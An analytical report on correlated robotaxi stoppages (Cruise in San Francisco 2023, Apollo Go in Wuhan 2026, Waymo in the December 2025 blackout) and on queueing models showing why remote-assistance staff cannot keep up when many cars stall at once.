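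By August 16, Cruise had changed its account, according to KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023). It now said a pedestrian had deliberately interfered with one car, which stopped and waited for advice from a remote agent. More pedestrians came into contact with the car and delayed it further. Other Cruise cars picking up or dropping off riders queued behind it and could not continue for about 15 minutes.

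In its first account, Cruise described a common-cause failure, in which one weak network held up about ten cars. In its second, it said one car stopped and the others got stuck behind it. But it still said that limited bandwidth had slowed the guidance its agents could give to several cars, and that slow data and dense crowds near the park had forced its field staff to move several cars themselves. KTVU's headline, which clears the festival of blame, therefore goes further than Cruise did.

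About ten Cruise cars stopped in North Beach and blocked traffic, and remote help was slow for at least some Cruise cars in the city that night. The claims about the pedestrian and the 15 minutes come only from Cruise. The company's statement doesn't make clear whether slow connections affected the cars in North Beach or only those near the park. Peskin thought the original cause hardly mattered, because the remote staff couldn't communicate with the cars in time.

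A phone mast in a dense city usually covers far less than four miles, so it isn't clear how a crowd that far away could have slowed the network in North Beach. The festival may instead have affected cars there through the shared staff. SFist (2023) reproduced a post by a local account that claimed to have overheard on a radio scanner that all of Cruise's agents were busy and North Beach would have to wait. If cars near the park were keeping the agents busy, the festival could have delayed help in North Beach even with a perfect phone signal there. An overheard radio message is weak evidence, but this explanation fits both of Cruise's accounts. Cruise said it fixed the problems and that they didn't recur on the festival's other two days.

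### Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of March 31, 2026, Apollo Go cars stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. The police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Zhang's *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (2026) describes videos of cars stopped on major roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing.

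The usual figure of at least 100 stopped cars comes from a traffic officer in a video by the Shanghai news outlet The Paper, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. A commentary by 数智研究社, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives 80 to 100. Estimates of the whole Wuhan fleet range from about 400 cars in 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) to over 1,000 in The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). So the outage stopped somewhere between a tenth and a quarter of the fleet, far too many cars to have failed independently.

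Police reported no injuries, although some online videos showed other vehicles hitting stopped robotaxis from behind. In one case involving an SUV and a robotaxi that had stopped suddenly, authorities ruled that both sides shared liability, according to ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026).

How long passengers waited depended largely on where their car stopped. One passenger's car halted just after turning a corner, and the screen showed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. Nobody had come after ten, so the passenger pressed the SOS button, reached an agent within seconds and got out. Staff might be able to reach one stuck car within five minutes on a quiet night.

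*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger named Lu who was stuck on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. Lu told the Chinese outlet Jiemian News that his 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. He repeatedly called customer service, but no one answered. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car said the cause was a "network issue". Baidu later offered him two free rides and two 20-yuan vouchers.

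HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* tells what appears to be the same man's story with different times. The car drove itself to the side of the road at around 10 p.m., after almost two hours, but Lu was still afraid to get out. Police and an Apollo Go driver reached him at around 11. If these times are right, he waited nearly three hours, and his car stopped well before the police received their first call. Either the times are imprecise or the trouble began earlier than the police bulletin suggests.

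Another passenger, Zhou, rode for more than ten minutes in a car that kept warning her of a problem and telling her not to open the door. It then stopped on an elevated road, where she waited until a passing traffic officer helped her leave. She still had to pay the fare. A passenger in 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) said that the emergency button kept cutting off his calls and that he rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. The doors opened, but for people in the middle lane of an expressway, getting out could have been more dangerous than staying inside.

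### What failed in Wuhan

The police's preliminary finding was a system failure, a term too broad to identify the cause. On April 2, the city's transport bureau said it would publish the results of its investigation. Five months later, Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily. Its customer service also gave conflicting answers, telling Jiemian News that the Wuhan service had resumed but also confirming on April 1 that Baidu had suspended it across the city.

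Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought that the link between the cars and Baidu's servers, rather than the driving software, had probably failed. Analysts in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that a cloud communication problem or a software flaw had triggered a "safe stop". Industry insiders told The Paper that a safety self-check had probably stopped the cars. These explanations can fit together, as the cars may have lost contact with the servers, failed a self-check and then entered a minimal risk condition. 数智研究社 presents a lost connection as the established cause but names no official source for it.

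The passengers' accounts partly support Zhu's view. Lu's car later drove itself to the roadside, so its driving software was either working all along or had recovered. Passengers could phone the police from their cars, so the public phone network hadn't failed completely. Both details suggest the fault was in Baidu's servers or the cars' connection to them. But one car's screen showed a message about a driving system malfunction, and a passenger would have little way of telling a software fault from a lost connection.

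The reports describe stopped cars only in Wuhan, though Apollo Go was operating in 26 cities. That suggests a fault in something that served Wuhan alone, such as a regional server, a map or a local setting. Nobody has explained why many of the city's other robotaxis apparently kept going. Some may have been parked or charging, and the officer may have counted only cars that were blocking a road.

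According to *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026), Apollo Go's Wuhan cars spent the following months in car parks, many under covers. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that China's authorisations for robotaxis were in force again in July, after a halt of several months. By August 3, people could again order rides in three districts of Wuhan, away from the busiest parts of the city.

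In Baidu's second-quarter results (Baidu, 2026), chief executive Robin Li said Apollo Go was "further strengthening its safety and operational capabilities". On the same day, August 18, Apollo Go updated its terms of use to list network faults, lost communication, hacking and power failures as known risks that riders accept. All four can stop many cars at once. The list doesn't show which of them, if any, occurred in March, and riders' acceptance of the risks doesn't protect other people on the road.

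The outage may have had a smaller forerunner in July 2024, when several Apollo Go cars stalled in Wuhan and caused a traffic jam, a month before the map fault. There is no evidence that the three events had the same cause. But when several cars stall together, even briefly, the operator should find out what they had in common before it adds more cars.

### Outside triggers and internal faults

A festival or a power cut affects a limited area, but a fault inside the company's system can reach every car that depends on the failed part, wherever it is. If a company has 4,000 cars in 15 cities, a power cut in one city might stop a few hundred of them, while a fault in software that every car runs could stop nearly all of them.

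An outside trigger may also disrupt the police, the phone network and other traffic, so help may come slowly. Peskin warned after the North Beach stoppage that an earthquake would leave the cars sitting "like bricks on your street". In Wuhan, the rest of the city was working normally, so police could help the passengers. But traffic was also moving at full speed around the stopped cars, so passengers were afraid to get out.

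Outsiders can investigate an external trigger more easily than an internal fault, because phone and power companies have their own records of overloaded networks and outages. When the fault is internal, the company running the cars holds most of the evidence. Researchers and other operators can learn little from Wuhan until Baidu or the city publishes what happened.

However, an outside trigger stops a fleet only if the cars share a weakness. The festival crowd presumably slowed the phones of San Francisco's taxi drivers too, and they kept driving. Cruise said its cars could also drive without remote help and would try to pull off the road if the network failed. If that is right, a slow network should have been a serious problem only for cars that already needed help. Cruise decided when its cars would need an answer from a person, even though it could not control the crowd.

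When a hundred cars at once follow the rule to stop if something goes wrong, they block the ring road and strand their passengers in fast traffic. Analysts in TechNode suspected Baidu had not fully considered this. Zhu said the cars should ideally pull over to the roadside, and Lu's car eventually did.

Waymo's remote staff advise its cars rather than drive them, and they depend on the same kind of connection that Zhu believes failed in Wuhan. The Next Web's argument that these "safety drivers" would turn such an outage into a mere inconvenience is therefore doubtful. A car that has lost its connection cannot receive their advice, so it needs to be able to leave the traffic lane by itself.

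## What happened in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stalled at dark traffic lights across the city. The public record is much more detailed than the one for Wuhan because California's Public Utilities Commission questioned Waymo about that evening and the city collected reports from its dispatchers, firefighters and bus drivers.

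### From the fire to nightfall

The fire began at 1:04 p.m. at the Mission Substation, at 8th and Mission Streets. Exponent's *SF X (Mission) Substation Outage Event* (2026), an engineering investigation for the utility, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), found that an arc flash, a violent electrical discharge through the air, ignited a cabinet of switching equipment. The initial fault left about 14,000 customers without power. Within two hours, roughly 130,000 were without power, PG&E (2025) said in its updates. PG&E's chief executive put the peak at about 4 p.m., when the company shut down the system so that firefighters could work safely, according to KTVU's *Power restored to much of San Francisco* (2025).

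A few lights had gone out before the fire. KQED reported that some power cuts began as early as 9 a.m., and Waymo (2026) told the Commission that the first signals went dark at about noon.

The city's records suggest that at least a few Waymo cars had notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours, although Waymo told the Commission that they had none. When the first fire crew reached the substation at 2:20 p.m., a Waymo car was blocking traffic, and firefighters had to move it to make room for other units, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of the city's emergency services. At around 2:30, someone called 311, the city's non-emergency line, about a robotaxi stalled under a dark signal at Divisadero Street and Geary Boulevard, according to *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* (Mondros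 and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025). By about 3 p.m., 911 dispatchers had begun calling Waymo's hotline for first responders.

Waymo also began returning some cars to their depots at about 3 p.m., but only because its own facilities had lost power. It kept carrying passengers.

At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above their usual level. Remote agents took longer to answer, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. The surge came at least an hour after the outage had peaked, so the number of dark signals can't fully explain its timing. The sun had just set, and traffic was probably heavy on the last Saturday evening before Christmas. Either could have made intersections harder for the cars to interpret, but Waymo's filing doesn't explain the timing.

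### The hour before the suspension

At 5:14 p.m., the city sent an ambulance to a location near 7th and Natoma Streets. A disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 to have the car moved and called again at 5:55 to ask when Waymo's field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. SFMTA doesn't say what had happened to the patient or whether the delay did any harm.

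At 5:32, firefighters set out for a building fire in Chinatown, near Grant Avenue, and the city sent the driverless car companies a message to avoid the area. The first unit arrived within four minutes. Another unit found a Waymo car fully blocking Grant Avenue, which Cruise's cars had blocked farther north in 2023. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

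Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m., almost an hour after the surge in requests began.

### Why suspending rides did not clear the streets

The city received the most reports about driverless cars between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo suspended its ride service. The suspension stopped new trips but left cars already on the road. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's incident response manager, Sam Cooper, said the company did not immediately cancel trips in progress because it tries to get riders safely to their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo said its cars completed most of those trips before pulling over or returning to a depot.

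The suspension did not help a car that had sent a confirmation request at 5:50 and still needed a person to respond. Empty cars also had to drive somewhere, often through the same dark intersections, where they might stop and send another request. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's post about the blackout, describes how the company directed the cars to pull over and park, then returned them to depots in waves. Parking the cars probably reduced the agents' workload, because a parked car doesn't need a response, but a car stuck in an intersection had to get out of it before it could park.

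The evening peak may also include delayed calls, since a driver behind a stalled car may wait a while before phoning the city. Some of the calls after 6 p.m. probably concerned cars that had stalled before the suspension. But dispatchers kept calling the hotline until about 8 p.m., which suggests that the trouble lasted well beyond 5:55.

The public learned of the suspension a little after 7 p.m., according to Mission Local (2025). Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had phoned one of Waymo's chief executives that Saturday and asked for the cars to be removed immediately. Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell suggest that Waymo may have withdrawn them because the city asked, not on its own initiative. They don't give the time of the mayor's call, which would help settle the question.

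PG&E had restored power to about 95,000 customers by 11 p.m. Waymo's cars were back on the roads on Sunday afternoon, according to Mission Local, though Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell date Waymo's announcement to 7 p.m. The company stayed out of the limited areas still without power. PG&E reconnected the last customers at 4:31 a.m. on Tuesday.

### 829 cars and 1,593 stoppages

A total of 829 Waymo cars were in the outage area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. on December 20. They logged 1,593 stoppage events, which the Commission defines as stops of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside assistance.

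In more than 96 percent of these events, the car later continued by itself, which leaves at most 63 that ended in manual retrieval. A Waymo spokesman said the company's roadside crews or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and first responders moved two cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency* (2026). Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

The figure of 1,500 Waymo stalls counts events, and a car that stopped at three intersections could add three to the total. Only 829 cars were there. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the area, so some stopped more than once. Many people have since repeated the figure as a number of cars. KQED wrote of "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority made the same mistake in its summary of the March hearing (SFCTA).

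The average was 1.9 events per car, but that doesn't show how many cars stalled at least once. If every car that stalled did so four times, only about 400 cars would have stalled.

Waymo says the total includes stops with ordinary causes, such as a congested merge or a queue behind another stopped vehicle. It also argues that only an expert review of each stop could determine whether the car needed help. Both points are reasonable, but Waymo did not provide a figure for an ordinary Saturday, so nobody outside the company and the Commission can estimate how many of the 1,593 events the blackout caused.

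Waymo also wrote in its post that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, or about eight per car. Even if every stoppage had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one stoppage for every four crossings. The cars could therefore cross dark intersections and usually did. But with hundreds of them on the road, they still stopped often enough to block streets across the city.

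### What the city counted

San Francisco identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The city counted each incident once, even if several people reported it, and left out general complaints that gave no location. Most of the reports came through 311. A quarter of the incidents involved more than one driverless car.

In seven of the recorded incidents, stalled Waymo cars blocked vehicles from Muni, the city's transit service, and delayed one by 41 minutes. One 311 caller described waiting almost 15 minutes to cross an intersection because a Waymo car was in front of a bus. The real number of incidents was probably higher, because transit staff reported others verbally and were too busy to write them down.

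The city counted 42 reported incidents, about one for every 38 of the 1,593 stoppages. Many stoppages were presumably short or caused little trouble, but some people may have sat behind a stalled car without phoning anyone. The number of stoppages that caused disruption was therefore probably somewhere between the two counts.

Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had to move a car, but the city documented at least four and believes there were more.

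Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's first responder hotline, totalling two hours and 36 minutes. The calls averaged five minutes, but one lasted 53, most of which the dispatcher spent on hold. The city's 911 centre received 3,978 calls that day, about 40 percent more than average. Most had nothing to do with driverless cars, but dispatchers waiting for Waymo to answer had less time for other callers.

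### What Waymo has not disclosed

Waymo at first refused to say how many of its cars had stalled, or when. At a conference before the Commission on January 9, 2026, its representative said both were trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later the company voluntarily released the totals, but not how long each stoppage lasted or where it happened.

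The number of cars stalled at once depends on how long the stoppages lasted, which Waymo's published figures don't show. If all 1,593 stoppages fell between 5 and 8 p.m. and lasted three minutes on average, about 27 cars were stalled at any moment. If they averaged 20 minutes, about 177 were. Fire chiefs and transit managers also need the locations, because ten cars stalled on quiet side streets do much less harm than ten on the roads around a fire station.

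When the Commission asked whether the stopped cars had passengers, Waymo described how riders can get help or leave a car but gave no number. Its filing also omits the number of confirmation requests, how long cars waited for answers and how many agents were working. Waymo later reported 70 agents, but as a general staffing figure rather than a count for that evening. At the March hearing, Waymo again declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA.

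### A precaution from the early days

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a confirmation request and waits for an agent to answer before it crosses. Waymo wrote in its post that it had adopted this practice "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment". The practice had worked in smaller outages, but on December 20 the cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed.

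The precaution made sense when Waymo had few cars, because asking a person causes little delay when agents have time to spare, and a wrong decision at a dark intersection could kill someone. But the number of requests depends on both the number of cars and the number of dark signals they meet. If one crossing in five had prompted a request (a made-up rate, for illustration), the 7,000 crossings would have produced 1,400 requests. A 30-car pilot with the same number of crossings per car would have sent about 50 over the whole day. The full fleet would have sent 140 in an outage with a tenth as many crossings. Waymo would therefore not have seen a surge of this size by running a pilot through a large blackout or a large fleet through a small one.

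The evidence for this account comes mostly from Waymo, but it fits what others observed. Most cars eventually drove on, as they would if they had been waiting for an answer. The company also had little reason to invent an explanation that blames its own outdated procedure. But a backlog that began at about 5 p.m. can't explain the car at the substation at 2:20 or the one at Divisadero and Geary. Those may have been routine stops unrelated to the blackout, or an early sign that the cars were having trouble.

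### Was it the phone network?

In the first days after the blackout, several experts suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection to the remote agents, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A Waymo spokesperson partly supported this theory on December 22, telling the San Francisco Standard that the outage's "impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations. The company's post the next day blamed the backlog, and neither that post nor its January filing mentioned connectivity.

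A complete loss of coverage is very unlikely, because the cars could not have sent Waymo a surge of requests without a connection. A partial loss is harder to rule out. Mobile masts often have backup batteries that last a few hours, so connections could have worsened late in the afternoon, just as the cars began to stall in larger numbers. A weak connection could also have slowed the video that an agent needed to see before answering.

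Still, a phone network failure would have shifted much of the blame away from Waymo, so the company's decision to drop that explanation suggests that connectivity was at most a minor cause. Cruise had also first blamed the network for its stoppage in North Beach and later changed its account.

### Did the cars reject the advice?

The law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested another possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, before Waymo published its explanation. He speculated that the agents may have been able to reach the cars but unable to propose anything the cars would accept. This is plausible in principle, because Waymo's cars can reject advice. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the San Francisco Fire Department, also told the March hearing that remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled car, so first responders have to.

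Rejected advice probably explains few of the 1,593 stoppages. At a dark signal, the agent mainly had to confirm the car's reading of the intersection, which gave the car less to reject than a proposed route would. Even after the agent confirmed the reading, other vehicles might have blocked the car. Rejection is a more likely explanation for some of the cars that needed manual retrieval, but Waymo hasn't published how often its cars rejected advice that evening.

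Smith also wondered whether the company had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests when too many came in. If agents answer requests strictly in the order they arrive, a car blocking an ambulance may wait behind dozens that are blocking nobody. Waymo told the March hearing that it had since set up a kind of triage for operational problems, which suggests its earlier arrangements were inadequate.

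### Koopman's "operational management failure"

Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He said the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

This largely agrees with Waymo's own account of the backlog. The disagreement is over whether managers should have prevented it. At 2:30 p.m. the case for suspending the service was still weak, since a few stalled cars are normal in San Francisco. By 3 p.m. it was stronger, because Waymo's depots had lost power and dispatchers were calling the hotline. By 5 p.m. Waymo could see requests rising far above normal, but it kept offering rides for almost another hour.

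Waymo's representatives said at the hearing that PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. But PG&E had warned in its 3:30 p.m. update that it could not yet confirm that power would return that day. Suspending service earlier would have left people with fewer ways to get home while the outage was disrupting transit, but it would also have given the cars about two hours of daylight to get off the streets before the surge. On balance, Koopman is right that Waymo waited too long.

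His argument that the software was not at fault is less convincing. Waymo had programmed the cars to request confirmation from agents at some intersections and wait for an answer. More agents could have shortened the waits, but better software could also have reduced the number of requests, and Waymo has since changed its software to do so. The blackout exposed a weakness in how the software and the agents worked together.

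Where the cars waited mattered too. A backlog of unanswered requests would mainly have inconvenienced passengers if the cars had been waiting at the kerb. Smith says that a system that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably shouldn't be called "level 4", the industry's grade for systems that can bring a car to a minimal risk condition without human help. His view is open to dispute because the current standard sets no minimum for how safe the stopping place must be, but he has been pushing for four years to add one.

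### Tesla's cars

Soon after the outage, Elon Musk posted that "Tesla robotaxis were unaffected by the SF power outage" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). He may well have been right, but Tesla's service in San Francisco had people in the driver's seat. In questions that Waymo answered in January, the Commission's judge gave Tesla as an example of a "drivered vehicle" with a driverless feature. A person at the wheel can take their turn at a dark intersection without sending a request to anyone. The post therefore doesn't show how Tesla's software would have managed without a driver, or whether the company's remote staff could have kept up.

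Musk also didn't say in his post how many Teslas were in the outage area. A small fleet could easily have had no recorded incidents even without drivers. The city recorded 42 incidents when 829 Waymo cars were in the area, so at the same rate 30 driverless cars would have had about 1.5. If the incidents were independent, the chance of those 30 cars having none would be about 22 percent.

Zoox would be a more useful comparison, because it had begun running robotaxis in the city with no driver controls. But it did not respond when the San Francisco Standard asked whether the blackout had disrupted its service.

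### An earlier warning and the March hearing

San Francisco had trouble with Waymo's hotline before the blackout. On June 8, 2025, while its emergency operations centre was active, the city sent driverless car companies several messages to avoid certain areas. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the calls without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message, according to SFMTA.

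Those five calls averaged almost eight minutes, longer than the average in December. So Waymo had evidence six months before the blackout that its hotline could fail in an emergency, even when the city made only a few calls. In December, the mayor again had to contact the company's leaders directly. Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency management director, said he reached them almost immediately, while her dispatchers waited on hold.

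City supervisors questioned Waymo about the blackout on March 2, 2026. Cooper took "full responsibility" for the communication failures. Asked about the hotline delays, he said, "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo's representatives said the surge in remote assistance requests had also slowed answers on the hotline. This suggests the two services shared staff or some other limited resource, so Waymo would have been hardest for first responders to reach when its cars were most likely to be in their way.

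Carroll objected that her crews had become "a default roadside assistance" for Waymo. The company agreed that the city relied too much on first responders to move its cars. The fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to feed their messages about areas to avoid directly into its software, but Cooper would not commit to this at the hearing. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood compared the 53-minute call with a state law, due to take effect in July, that would require an answer within 30 seconds.

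Mahmood also asked how Waymo could justify relying on agents in the Philippines during an emergency in San Francisco. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, replied that their location had made no difference. The latency figures support him, since an extra tenth of a second can't account for a stop of two minutes or more. The number of agents available is a more serious concern. Jain said Waymo studies demand closely and can add agents when needed, but on December 20 it did not add them fast enough to prevent the backlog. Cooper said the company had since improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, but when supervisors asked how many people it had hired for this, he could not say.

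## Why remote operators cannot keep up when many cars are stuck

A rough estimate of how many agents Waymo would need in a major incident starts with how many cars one agent can look after.

### How many cars one agent can support

Robotics researchers call this number fan-out. It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a car runs on average before it needs a human again, and on the handling time, which is how long the human then spends on it. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, worked it out from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. If a robot needs one minute of help after every nine minutes alone, it takes up a tenth of that person's time, so the person can run ten of them. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, gave the same rule in this form:

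Fan-out = neglect time ÷ handling time + 1

The division gives the number of other robots the person can help while the first one runs alone, and the 1 stands for the first robot.

Robotaxi companies keep their request rates secret, so the inputs here are assumptions. Suppose that on a normal day each car needs an agent once every 60 minutes, and each request takes the agent 30 seconds. Fan-out is then 60 ÷ 0.5 + 1, or 121, so the 70 agents Waymo had on duty in February 2026 could support 8,470 cars. This is their saturation point, the number of cars at which all the agents are busy and more cars only add waiting time. Waymo's 3,000 cars would have kept about 25 of the 70 agents busy at any moment, and the 4,000 it had by November would have kept 33 busy. Under these assumptions, Waymo had more than enough agents for a normal day.

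In a blackout, a car might meet a dark signal and need an agent after every 3 minutes of driving. If the agent takes 2 minutes to study the intersection and respond, fan-out falls to 3 ÷ 2 + 1, or 2.5, and the saturation point of the same 70 agents falls to 175 cars. Each car then takes up 40 percent of an agent's time, as much as 48 cars do on a normal day.

Research on robots suggests that both times may get worse together. Olsen and Goodrich argued that neglect time shrinks as a robot's surroundings get harder to handle. They also argued that each robot takes more effort as one person handles more of them, because the person has to remember what each one was doing.

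Even the normal-day figure is probably too high. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested the two most common fan-out formulas and found that both overestimate how many robots a person can manage. They attribute this to neglect time, which they say mixes up how long a robot can run alone with how long its operator believes it can. That problem matters less at Waymo, where the car's software triggers each request and nobody watches the car beforehand. But the formula also assumes that each robot's performance is independent of the others', which isn't true of cars in the same traffic jam.

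### How long a stuck car waits

If 800 cars are in the blackout area, roughly as many as Waymo had there in December 2025, the fleet is at more than four times its saturation point. The delay follows from the cycle each car goes through. A car drives for the neglect time, Z, and then stands still for a time R, which covers both the wait for an agent and the help itself. It therefore sends one request every Z + R minutes, and N cars together send N ÷ (Z + R) requests a minute. Once the queue has settled, the agents clear requests as fast as the cars send them. If X is the number cleared per minute, then X = N ÷ (Z + R), which rearranges to:

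R = N/X − Z

Seventy agents who take 2 minutes per request handle 35 requests a minute. With 800 cars, the time a car is stopped per request, R, is 800/35 − 3, or about 20 minutes, nearly 18 of which it spends waiting for an agent. Since 35 cars start moving each minute and each drives for 3 minutes before it needs help again, only 105 cars are driving at any moment. The other 695 are stopped, 70 of them with an agent and 625 in the queue.

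This is a closed queue, in which the same cars keep coming back and a car that is already waiting can't send another request. The queue therefore stops growing once most of the fleet is in it. By then, the size of the fleet no longer affects how many cars are moving. Whether the area had 175 cars or 400, 105 would be driving. With 175, the other 70 would be with agents, and with 400, the other 295 would be stopped. Each car above 175 adds one more stopped car to the street without increasing the number of passengers carried.

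The queue also forms quickly. If all 800 cars were driving when the lights failed and their requests came at random, about 440 would be stopped after three minutes and about 670 after ten.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves out the short waits that occur by chance even when there are enough agents.

| Blackout example with 800 cars | Minutes stopped per request | Cars stopped at any moment |
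|---|---|---|
| 70 agents, a request every 3 minutes, 2 minutes to handle | 19.9 | 695 |
| 140 agents | 8.4 | 590 |
| 320 agents | 2.0 | 320 |
| Handling takes 30 seconds | 2.7 | 380 |
| A request every 10 minutes | 12.9 | 450 |
| A request every 30 minutes | 2.0 | 50 |

Eliminating the queue would take 320 agents, because each of the 800 cars needs 2 minutes of help in every 5 (800 × 2/5 = 320). Even then, 320 cars would be stopped at any moment, each with its own agent. Reducing the number of requests works much better. If each car went 21 minutes without needing help, 70 agents would be just enough on average. If it went 30 minutes, fewer than one in a hundred requests would find all 70 agents busy, and only about 50 cars would be stopped at any moment.

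The 20-minute delay depends heavily on the assumed inputs. If agents needed only 30 seconds to confirm a dark signal, the delay would be under 3 minutes. But the example also assumes that all 70 agents can work on one city. The 2,200 cars elsewhere would keep about 18 of them busy on a normal day, which would leave 52 for the blackout and raise the delay to about 28 minutes.

The example is also much worse than the real blackout. In it, 70 agents would clear 6,300 requests over three hours, nearly all from cars that had been stopped for about 20 minutes. Waymo logged 1,593 stoppage events in eleven hours. Even if they all fell between 5 and 8 p.m., that is only about nine a minute, and 70 agents taking 2 minutes per request could have cleared 35 a minute. Yet Waymo says a backlog formed. There may have been many more requests than stoppages, because a car that got moving within two minutes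 doesn't count as a stoppage. The requests may have come in short bursts, or the agents may have been fewer or slower than the example assumes. Waymo hasn't published the figures needed to tell which explanation is right.

*An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found a similar threshold for remotely driven trucks. Six operators for every ten trucks were enough to complete every trip with almost no queue, but with fewer operators, losses rose steeply. The ratio doesn't apply to robotaxis, because driving a truck remotely keeps an operator busy for much longer than giving a robotaxi advice. But the threshold suggests that a company could keep reducing its staff for some time without noticing a problem, and then run into a large one.

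### Why a pilot looks well staffed

A 30-car pilot would need 12 agents to avoid a queue in the same blackout. A company that is still developing its cars may well have that many trained people. If it has a human monitor in every car, it needs no remote agents for the blackout.

A pilot with 30 cars and only two agents would fail as badly as the large fleet, with 27 cars stopped and a delay of 27 minutes per request. But a few employees could collect those 27 cars in an evening, so the company might never work out what the same delay would mean for 800 cars.

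As the service grows, the company reduces the number of agents per car, and it has a sound mathematical reason to do so. Because the ups and downs of independent requests tend to cancel out, a large pool of agents needs proportionally less spare capacity than a small one. Call centres use a rule known as square-root staffing, in which a is the average number of agents who are busy:

Agents needed = a + 2√a

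The second term is the spare capacity. With a factor of 2, roughly 3 percent of requests wait. The company can choose a larger factor to reduce that share.

On the normal-day assumptions, 30 cars occupy one agent a quarter of the time, but under the rule they need two agents, or one for every 15 cars. A fleet of 3,000 cars needs 35 agents, or one for every 86 cars, and a fleet of 12,000 needs 120, or one for every 100. Passengers in all three services would wait about equally rarely. Waymo's staffing of one agent for every 43 cars looks generous by this rule.

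The rule works only while requests are independent. It gives a fleet of 3,000 cars 10 spare agents. A correlation of only 0.01 between any two cars' need for help would raise the standard deviation of the number of busy agents from about 5 to about 28, according to the formula for correlated failures given earlier. Keeping two standard deviations of spare capacity would then take 55 agents instead of 10. As the fleet grows further, spare capacity has to grow almost in proportion, so pooling saves very little. In a 30-car pilot, the same correlation raises the standard deviation by only 14 percent, too little to notice.

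Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied how to staff a remote centre when requests come in batches. In their main example, a single car creates a batch when a computer simulates several ways the scene ahead could develop and sends each version to a different person. They note that bursts of requests and groups of cars travelling close together would also create batches. The requests from hundreds of cars in a blackout are arguably a very large batch.

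In the usual theory of pooling, the number of independent requests grows along with the staff, so random swings in workload become smaller relative to the staff. Daw and colleagues instead let the size of each batch of requests grow along with the staff, while batches arrived as often as before. The workload then jumped when a batch arrived and drained steadily afterwards, and the jumps stayed as large relative to the staff however big the centre became. Hiring in proportion to the fleet therefore doesn't make a centre any better at absorbing an event that affects the whole fleet.

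They still concluded that a remote centre needs far fewer people than a service with a safety driver in every car. They based their staffing calculations on Waymo's and Cruise's 2018 reports of how often test cars needed a human, so the conclusion is most convincing for ordinary driving.

*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) estimates that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could meet ordinary demand across the United States if every car drove itself and needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours. The estimate uses the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to calculate the chance that a caller will find every agent busy. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston alone at any given moment. If they all needed a remote driver at once, there would be more than seven cars for every operator in the country.

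The 397 hours come from Waymo's 2018 disengagement rate in California. Test cars with a safety driver on board may also have sent routine requests that weren't counted as disengagements, so the real need for staff could be much higher. A higher staffing estimate would raise Goodall's national total but wouldn't solve the problem in Boston, because nobody would keep enough operators on duty to drive every car in a city.

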